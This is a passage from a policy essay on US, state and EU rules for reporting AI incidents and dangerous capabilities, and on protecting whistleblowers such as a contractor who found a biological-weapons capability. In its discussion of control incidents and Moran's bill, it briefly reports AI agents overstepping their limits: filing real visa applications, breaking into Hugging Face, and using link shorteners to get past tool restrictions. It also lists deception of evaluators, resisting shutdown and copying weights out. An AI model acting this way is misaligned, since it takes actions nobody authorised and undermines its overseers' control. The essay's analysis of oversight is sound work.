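The warning cites no statute and sets no fine. A president cannot normally create new duties for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. A task force that the President appoints has no more power over companies than he does. A developer that ignored the demand would therefore probably break no law, unless some other rule required the report.

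The administration could look for authority elsewhere. Reviving Biden's use of the Defense Production Act would give the demand a legal basis, though it would be an embarrassing reversal. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that mislead their customers. The commission might be able to sue a developer that hid an incident while advertising its model as safe, but this power does not create a general duty to report. Developers also know that Commerce took two of Anthropic's models offline in June with a single letter.

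*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. "Other issues" could one day include a test result like the contractor's, but the announced examples all involve something going wrong. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on risks that include biosecurity.

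### Control incidents and near misses

The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can take actions by themselves. The practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The document also defines the terms that the task force's demand left undefined.

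A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's explicit or implied limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so when an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the result is not primarily a control incident. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

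The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, because the operator wanted a practice form completed and the agent filed real ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face also fits it well. Under California's law, that case depended on whether the models had used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. The agencies' definition requires only that the agents did something significant that nobody had told them to do, in breach of their limits, and they plainly did.

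The word "significant" is still open to interpretation. Agents work around small restrictions often enough that one of Anthropic's four categories was using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to set their own criteria for incident severity, and leave a common severity score for future work.

The practices call for companies to notify the government as well as affected parties, and Hoefer notes that they create channels for sending information about incidents and near misses to all three agencies. They also call for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, which would give officials much more information than California's short form does. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the practices. The system is also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information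 as an area for future work.

The contractor's discovery is neither a control incident nor a near miss, because a model does not breach its operator's controls by giving a dangerous answer to an authorised question. A model that follows every instruction could show thousands of people how to make a weapon without causing a control incident.

### The November offer of lighter liability

Within about a month, the task force had moved from threatening companies to offering them incentives. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post on a software company's website that relies on an administration official, reported that the task force met in mid-November and advised federal agencies to ease their liability policies for 12 months. Agencies were to explicitly limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents.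 Officials thought the existing standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

Companies have good reason to want this. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which helps prevent the next incident but is equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. The advice deals with only part of that risk. A federal agency's promise of restraint does not bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and California's Attorney General was already investigating the Hugging Face breach. The advice also lacks the force of a statute, so a company that admitted a failure in 2026 might face a less lenient agency in 2028.

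The 12-month limit might help, since the Environmental Protection Agency's one-time offer to chemical companies in the 1990s drew a large response. But those companies knew exactly what each overdue study would cost them, and they already had a legal duty to report. An AI company with no such duty may prefer to say nothing, since an agency cannot punish it over an incident that nobody discovers. Emergent describes the new offer as covering security incidents, so it has no clear benefit for a developer with a worrying biology result.

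### What Moran's bill would make reportable

Moran's House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June, 11 days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. It covers capabilities as well as incidents.

The bill would apply only to models and developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates. The Secretary would have 180 days to write regulations with "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill could also cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, if the change pushes the model over a threshold. It does not require a model to have been released, so it could apply to models that companies use only internally.

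If Commerce based the threshold on computing power, a company would know before training ended that its model was covered. If Commerce based it on capability alone, a company might have to run the dangerous-capability test to learn whether it had to report the result, and could avoid being covered by not running the test.

A developer would have to report any of the following:

1. Behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown.
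2. Theft of a model's weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out.
3. Capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks.
4. Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think the implications could be serious.
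5. Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by giving uplift to those who would otherwise lack the ability.
6. Near misses that would have posed a serious risk and that luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented.
7. Anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The clause on escaping control excludes some behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but the clauses on cyberattacks and weapons have no such exception. A positive result in a test for biological uplift is therefore reportable, even though the tester was looking for it. This covers a gap in the state laws.

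The near-miss clause is also broader than the agencies' definition because it covers misuse by people, expressly including cases where harm did not happen because a user lacked the skill or the intent. Under the bill, Anthropic would have had to consider whether serious harm was "reasonably likely" while its biological weapons filters were off for about 50,000 people working for vendors. It is at least arguable that harm was reasonably likely with that many people, although most of them presumably had no interest in weapons.

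Some of the drafting needs work. The phrase "when unprompted" fits AI research badly, because nearly everything a model does starts with an instruction. A developer could argue that its model automates research only when told to, so the developer never has to report the ability. The duty also starts when the developer believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability is not an event. A court would probably treat the discovery of the capability as the relevant event, since the list would otherwise make no sense, but Congress could easily fix the wording.

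### Deadlines and penalties

The developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. Commerce could set a shorter period, and would have to do so for imminent or continuing risks of serious harm. The first report could be incomplete, and the developer would supplement it as it learned more. The nuclear rule's interim report is similar, but is due within 60 days instead of seven.

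A week is too short to run an uplift trial, so officials would receive many reports based on transcripts and question sets. That is defensible if everyone treats the first report as provisional, but it would be a problem if reports led to restrictions on the model before anyone had checked them, as Amazon's report about Fable 5 did.

Read literally, "reasonably believes" requires the developer to hold the belief, so a company could escape the reporting duty by avoiding forming one. New York's wording is harder to evade because it depends on what the company has learned. The federal bill also does not require testing, which leaves it open to the objection that the reporting duty rewards ignorance.

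Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, after notice and a hearing, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that reported 60 days late could owe up to $120 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's law. Actual fines would probably be far lower, because Commerce must consider how serious the violation was, how culpable the developer was and whether it tried in good faith to comply. DuPont likewise paid only a small fraction of the maximum it faced.

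Commerce could also inspect records and subpoena witnesses. These powers might matter more than the fines, because there is little other evidence of a hidden test result.

### How officials could use the reports

The bill contains two use restrictions, and they differ in scope.

One provision would bar anyone from using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. For example, a person injured by a weapon could not show a jury the developer's report admitting that the model gave beginners real help with such weapons. The person could still use the contractor's original notes, because the contractor did not write them solely for the report.

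The other restriction would bar federal, state and local authorities from using what a developer had reported to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Prosecutors could still rely on facts they obtained independently of the report. This implies that they could not use the report as a lead, a protection that Thomas Butler, the plague researcher, lacked. The bill does not specify who must prove where the evidence came from. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court put that burden on prosecutors in criminal cases where the government has compelled testimony in return for immunity.

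Both restrictions protect only the developer that submitted the report. The bill would not protect an engineer or contractor named in it. If an engineer had caused the problem by breaking a law, prosecutors could use the report against the engineer but not against the company. A manager might therefore hesitate to tell the company's lawyers everything.

A large exception weakens the restriction on governments by letting any agency use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose a developer reports that its model has dangerous hacking abilities, and the next day Commerce sends it a letter requiring an export licence. Commerce would say the letter prevents a risk, and the exception seems to favour that reading even though the developer would call the letter regulation. Officials need to be able to act on what they learn, but a developer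 that reads the bill with June in mind will not feel very safe.

Commerce could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the same restrictions would bind them. The restrictions protect a developer from having its report used against it, but they do not stop an intelligence agency from using a reported hacking capability for its own attacks. Critics of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had the same fear about reported software flaws.

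The Secretary would also have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee heads about any report of an imminent or continuing serious risk. This would make it harder for an administration to conceal a report, but ten more offices would have to protect sensitive information. A further 30-day deadline is confusingly drafted and could be read as applying only to supplemental reports.

Congress may have another reason to want its own copy. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, which is supposed to be an independent division of Commerce, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same officials assessed reports under Moran's bill, a developer might worry that its political standing would affect their assessment. The bill would let the Secretary choose which body handles the reports and does not require that body to be independent.

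### A clearinghouse that also hears from outsiders

Moran's bill provides for reports only from developers. In their 2024 paper on coordinated disclosure, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed an early-warning system in which developers, independent evaluators and others would send evidence of dual-use capabilities to a clearinghouse, which they call the coordinator. Some would report because the law required it and others voluntarily. The coordinator would pass the noteworthy reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to study the danger and prepare for it. Moran's bill would allow Commerce to share reports with other agencies but creates no comparable route to private defenders, such as DNA synthesis companies.

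Reports from outside finders would also provide a check on developers. If two university teams reported a capability that the developer had not disclosed to the coordinator, officials would know to ask why. But accepting outside reports would also bring in more weak ones, as happens with child abuse hotlines that take calls from everyone.

A third approach is for the government to test the models itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part, supply materials such as code and weights on request, and pay at least $1 million a day if they deployed a system without complying. Government testing would address developers that prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities, which a reporting law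 cannot do alone. It would also give the government far more power over releases and concentrate the companies' most valuable secrets in one place.

| | Who reports | What they report | Recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's proposed rule, 2024 (abandoned) | Developers | Training plans, security and test results | Commerce | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
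| Task force's demand, October 2026 | Developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials | Unspecified |
| Three agencies' practices, October 2026 | Companies that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |
| Moran's bill | Developers that Commerce designates | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Commerce | Up to $2 million a day |
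| Clearinghouse proposal, 2024 | Developers and outside finders | Dual-use capabilities | A coordinator | Depends on what Congress makes mandatory |

### Objections to the bill

Vague wording is the most serious problem with the capability clauses. "Could materially enable or accelerate" describes what almost any leading model can now do for a hacker. The weapons clause at least compares what users can do with the model to what they could do without it. The cyberattack clause makes no such comparison, even though the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether weaker models could find the same flaws. A cautious developer would report every new model, and probably every improvement to it, so Commerce would learn little from the reports.

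Moran's bill does direct Commerce to describe the reportable categories clearly and to minimise ambiguity and unnecessary burden. Leaving details to regulations also makes sense when tests change every few months. But developers would not know what the law required until Commerce wrote the rules, and Commerce might write them badly. Congress could reduce the problem by adding a comparison with existing tools to the cyberattack clause and letting developers report routine improvements in a single quarterly filing.

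The immunity could also be too generous. A company might report a danger, release the model anyway and then argue that regulators had learned of the danger only from its report. The restriction on governments would make it hard for a state to act even where its own law forbade the release. The state could in principle investigate for itself and use whatever it found independently, but an investigator who had already read the report might struggle to show that the later evidence did not come from it. Officials also cannot easily learn from reports that they are forbidden to use in writing rules. A narrower rule would bar penalties based on the report but leave every government free to regulate the model in future.

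The public would also see very little. The bill exempts reports from federal and state disclosure laws and, unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, does not require an annual summary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. If companies could satisfy the law by reporting privately to Commerce, some might publish less than they do now.

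Secrecy is easier to justify for reports of capabilities than for reports of incidents. If an agent breaks into people's computers, they need to know, whereas a public notice about an unreleased model's weapons capability would mainly create an information hazard. Commerce could still publish the number of reports it received in each category and what it did about them, without naming any models.

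### The contractor under the federal measures

The task force's demand is addressed to companies, so it does not bind the contractor, and the contractor's client has had no incident to disclose. The same is true under the voluntary practices.

Moran's bill would probably require the developer to report if Commerce had designated the model. The contractor's finding closely matches the weapons clause. That clause refers to capabilities and makes no exception for those that safeguards will later block, which weakens any objection that the contractor tested a helpful-only version and that the public version will refuse such questions. The developer would do better to argue that the evidence is weak, as it was for biology in the Amazon trial, but it would then have to explain why a comparison with a search engine was not enough for a reasonable belief.

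The seven days would start, at the latest, when a responsible member of the developer's staff understood the contractor's message. They might start earlier if a court treated the contractor as the developer's agent and attributed the contractor's knowledge to the developer. The bill does not settle this. A developer could protect itself by requiring testers to pass on alarming results within a day.

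The contractor would have no duty to report to Commerce and no immunity for doing so. Because the bill would not require the contractor's report, the bill's use restrictions and secrecy rules would probably not apply to it, and the developer could still sue over the confidentiality agreement. Commerce could subpoena the contractor, who could not use the agreement to refuse to testify, but officials would first have to suspect that the contractor had relevant information.

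Even so, the bill would give the contractor more leverage inside the company. At present, a contractor who raises the finding can only urge the developer to tell someone. Under the bill, a dated message to the developer's staff would be evidence of when the company knew, and each day the company failed to report after the deadline could add $2 million to its penalty.

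## Whistleblower protections and how a duty to report changes them

Moran's bill would give legal weight to the contractor's message to the developer, but the contractor could still lose work for sending it. Whistleblower laws bar retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, against people who report wrongdoing or danger. They do not require anyone to report. Most of them protect employees who report lawbreaking, so they may not cover the contractor, who may not be an employee and would be reporting a dangerous capability that is legal for a model to have.

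### The Right to Warn letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

That June he and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The article noted that the signers gave few details of what they had seen. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that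 worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

In July 2024 OpenAI employees filed a complaint under securities law, alleging that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to impede reports to the agency about possible securities violations. But Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that this route depends on a company having misled its investors. If a developer had made no public promises about safety, it could build something very dangerous and its staff would have nothing to report to the SEC.

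### Who may report what

California's SB 53 and the EU's Whistleblower Directive are in force, and the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, listed no action after the bill's referral to committee when last updated in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still awaiting a vote in August.

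| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, among others |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act |
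| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and some colleagues | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies, and in some cases the public |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation | Set by national law |
| Confidentiality agreements | Developers may not make or enforce one that blocks a protected report | Nobody can sign away the protections | No liability for breaking one if the person reasonably thought it necessary to reveal a breach |

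SB 53 is unusual in protecting people who report dangers that break no law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so a biosecurity researcher on the developer's staff could report the contractor's finding to the Attorney General. The definition covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, which weakens any argument by the developer that a model it keeps locked down endangers nobody. The researcher also needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

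It's less clear which employees qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the wording could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team handling catastrophic risks. An engineer who found the result while fixing something else might have no protection. LawAI also criticises the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, because nobody can calculate the toll of a new kind of risk in advance. New York's general whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to a single person.

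An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal while the case continues must consider the dismissal's chilling effect on colleagues. These rules probably deter companies more than the state's fine for retaliation does. LawAI puts that fine at no more than $10,000, compared with a maximum of $1 million for failing to report an incident.

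Sayidali and colleagues describe the federal bill as protecting employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger. The bill's text is narrower, because the violation it describes is a failure to respond appropriately to the danger, not the danger itself. Read literally, the bill might not protect the contractor's first message to the developer, because the developer has not yet had a chance to respond. A court might read the bill more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

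The European directive has a similar gap. It covers breaches of EU rules and acts that defeat their purpose, but a model provider does not breach the AI Act by discovering that its model is dangerous. If the provider failed to assess and reduce the risk, that would be a breach, and its staff could report it.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a group of experts convened by California's governor, recommended whistleblower protections and safe harbours for outside evaluators. Of these, SB 53 includes only the whistleblower protections, and legislators removed contractors from their coverage before the bill passed. LawAI considers this exclusion a serious limitation because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

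Some people whom developers call contractors may legally be employees. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business. The presumption has exceptions, including one for some contracts between genuine businesses, so it would help an individual tester more than an evaluation company.

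New York covers individual contractors more clearly. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects employees and many self-employed contractors. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing the danger is lawful. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A self-employed tester in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, even though California has a whistleblower law specifically for AI.

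Section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code also protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and they cannot waive that protection. The law might cover an employee of a developer that sells its models to the government, though the developer could argue that the danger must relate to the federal contract.

The federal AI bill names independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. If a developer pays a testing company, which pays the tester, the developer may not count as the tester's employer and could then end the testing company's contract without clearly violating the bill. The EU directive deals with this by also protecting companies that the reporter owns or works for. Neither does much to help an unpaid researcher with no working relationship with the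 developer.

### How a company's duty protects its staff

A duty on the company can protect its employees without any change to the whistleblower laws. Suppose a developer in California knows of the contractor's result and tells nobody. An engineer outside the safety team wants to report it, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers only violations of the law, and the company hasn't broken any. If a statute required the company to report within seven days, as Moran's bill would, its silence on the eighth day would be a violation. The engineer could then report the result to the state with protection under section 1102.5.

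SB 53 already works this way for incidents. According to LawAI, the failures that any employee may report include not reporting a critical safety incident, making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and departing from the company's published safety framework. The last could cover some capability findings. If a large developer's framework commits it to extra safeguards once a model can help beginners make biological weapons, and the developer ignores that commitment after seeing the contractor's result, any of its employees may report the breach.

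This protection may not cover an employee who goes to the government early, because a company that still has three days left to report has not broken the law. Employees also may not know whether the company has already reported in confidence. They need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and LawAI points out that telling staff about a report helps companies by avoiding unnecessary complaints to the Attorney General. The chemical rule is more reliable because it requires the company to tell the employee in writing what it did with the information.

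A company's duty to report also changes only which disclosures are protected, not who is protected. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so a genuine independent contractor in California would remain unprotected even if the developer broke a reporting duty.

### Putting the duty on individuals

A personal duty would give the contractor a stronger defence against the developer, because a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a report that a statute requires. A tester could also tell a manager that staying silent would be an offence, which is easier than saying that the manager has made a bad decision.

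The people who see alarming transcripts are often junior. A vendor's worker who rates a model's answers may not know whether a protocol the model describes would work, and may not be allowed to run further tests. If that worker has a personal duty to report, a company under investigation can blame the worker. Senior executives can truthfully say that nobody told them, and they can better afford lawyers.

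A duty to report can also discourage late reports. A tester might wait three months for better evidence, then realise that the first result was serious. Reporting it then would reveal that the tester had already broken the law, so the tester would have a reason never to report it. A legislature could avoid this by excusing people who report late but before an investigation begins.

A duty to report would also discourage testers from putting findings in writing. A dated note shows when its author knew about the danger, so a nervous tester might mention the result by phone or leave it out of a weekly summary. A law could reduce this risk by letting testers meet their duty with a written message to a named safety officer. The message would then protect the tester, and the officer would have to decide whether to tell the government.

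### Nuclear workers

US nuclear law imposes reporting duties on senior people and protects the employees below them. Part 21 requires directors and responsible officers to report serious defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of nuclear licensees and of their contractors when they report suspected violations of nuclear safety law to their employer or the government. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, if they have told the employer why it is unlawful.

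The NRC wrote Part 21 to carry out another section of the Act that contains section 211, so a company that hides a reportable defect violates that Act. An engineer who exposes the concealment is reporting a violation as well as a danger. The NRC also bars employment agreements and settlements that discourage workers from bringing concerns to it.

Vera English's case shows how an employer can turn a safety duty against the person who complains. English worked in a laboratory at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. In 1984 she told managers and the NRC that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company's response did not satisfy her, she left a contaminated table uncleaned, marked the spots with red tape and showed them to her supervisor a few days later. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, and she eventually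 lost her job.

A Labor Department judge found that General Electric had retaliated against Vera English, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her complaint because she had missed a 30-day deadline. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not prevent her from suing under state law. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1992.

Section 211 still denies protection to a worker who deliberately causes a violation without the employer's direction. This exclusion makes sense for a saboteur, but employers can also invoke it against someone like English. An AI tester who switched off a filter to prove that it mattered, or took transcripts home as evidence, could face a similar accusation.

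Decades of legal protection also did not remove nuclear workers' fear of reporting. In March 2016 the NRC warned the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, that operations staff at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The nuclear arrangement avoids most of the problems of a personal duty on junior staff, but it still depends on the regulator noticing when staff stop raising concerns.

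### Retaliation at AI companies

The clearest dispute so far concerns OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out.

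Neither side has published enough to settle this. Even if Korbak is right, SB 53 might not protect what he told METR, which is neither a government authority nor his manager. It could have protected him if he had reported the same information to the Attorney General. This gap is serious when companies rely on outside evaluators, because the law is least helpful to employees who speak to the people best able to check their claims. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

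Other cases are in dispute. A former xAI engineer sued in California in June 2026, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he now heads an AI safety think tank. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

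These cases show that safety staff have lost their jobs after raising concerns, but not how often staff lose their jobs for doing so. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and another thought that going to the government would breach a confidentiality agreement. A few quotations cannot show how common these views are. Subtle retaliation is the hardest kind to prove in court.

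The internal channels have their own weaknesses. Under SB 53, large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and must share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that nothing explicitly stops them from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause, a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation.

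Little public evidence exists on how much AI workers use official hotlines. California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year from January 2027. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports. Even reliable figures would be ambiguous, since few reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff do not trust the hotline.

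Slow enforcement may also deter people from reporting. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint, and another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He killed himself before the questioning ended. The federal AI bill would use the aviation law's procedures, but a worker could move the case to federal court if the department did not decide it within 180 days.

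### Trade secrets, classified findings and the press

A federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Wilson and colleagues cite this law to argue that whistleblowing need not help competitors. They also doubt that a finding of serious risk is necessarily a trade secret, although the method behind it might be.

The immunity is less useful for a lawful capability. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code requires that the disclosure be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The contractor does not suspect one, unless the developer has lied to officials or broken its safety framework. A company duty to report would help too, because the contractor could then report the company for staying silent after the deadline. The immunity also refers only to trade-secret law, so the developer could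 still try to sue for breach of contract.

Classified findings need a separate reporting route. A person who believes a secret code-breaking result is dangerous cannot lawfully take it to a journalist, or even to an official who lacks clearance. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. The federal AI bill has no special procedure for classified material and protects only "lawful" acts, so a worker who sent such material to the wrong member of Congress might lose protection. A reporting law should name a cleared recipient, such as an inspector general, and let employees ask where to go without revealing the secret.

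The word "lawful" also means that the bill would not protect a tester who broke export rules by emailing controlled biological instructions to a foreign safety institute.

Most of these laws do not protect people who go to the press. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The EU directive protects it if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if officials did not take appropriate action within a set time, normally three months, after an earlier report. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel.

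Public disclosure can force a company or agency to act, which is a strong argument for allowing it when officials ignore a report. But it also risks spreading information that people could use to cause harm. A law could protect people who reveal that a company has ignored a serious danger without protecting the publication of dangerous instructions. It could also require whistleblowers to give officials a fair chance to respond before going public.

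### What the contractor may do, must do and risks

No law in force requires the contractor to tell a government about this finding. The agreement allows the contractor to tell the developer's staff. The contractor should send a dated, written message to the staff responsible for biological risks that clearly describes the comparison with a search engine. If those staff count as covered employees under SB 53, they can take the finding to the Attorney General or a federal authority with protection that the contractor lacks. The contractor could also ask the developer for written consent to report the finding.

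If the developer does nothing, the contractor's options depend partly on where the work takes place. In New York, an individual contractor who has tried to resolve the problem internally is probably protected from retaliation if they report the danger to a public body. In California, the contractor would have to show that they are legally an employee and that they are one of the employees SB 53 covers. In the EU, a self-employed tester is protected only if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the AI Act or another relevant law. An American contractor working for an American company may have difficulty relying on the European rules.

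Where those protections don't apply, the developer could sue a contractor for reporting to the government, seeking damages or a court order against further disclosure. The developer might struggle to prove that a confidential report to officials caused it a loss, but defending the case could still cost the contractor more than the work paid. The developer could also stop hiring the contractor without giving a reason.

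If the developer refuses to act, the contractor should therefore call a lawyer first. The lawyer can look for a violation that the contractor would be legally protected for reporting, such as a false statement to investors or a broken promise in the safety framework, and can check whether the transcripts contain export-controlled information. If there is no violation and the danger still seems serious, the contractor can give officials a short confidential account of the model, the test and the result, without the instructions. That would be defensible, but at present the contractor would bear most of the risk.
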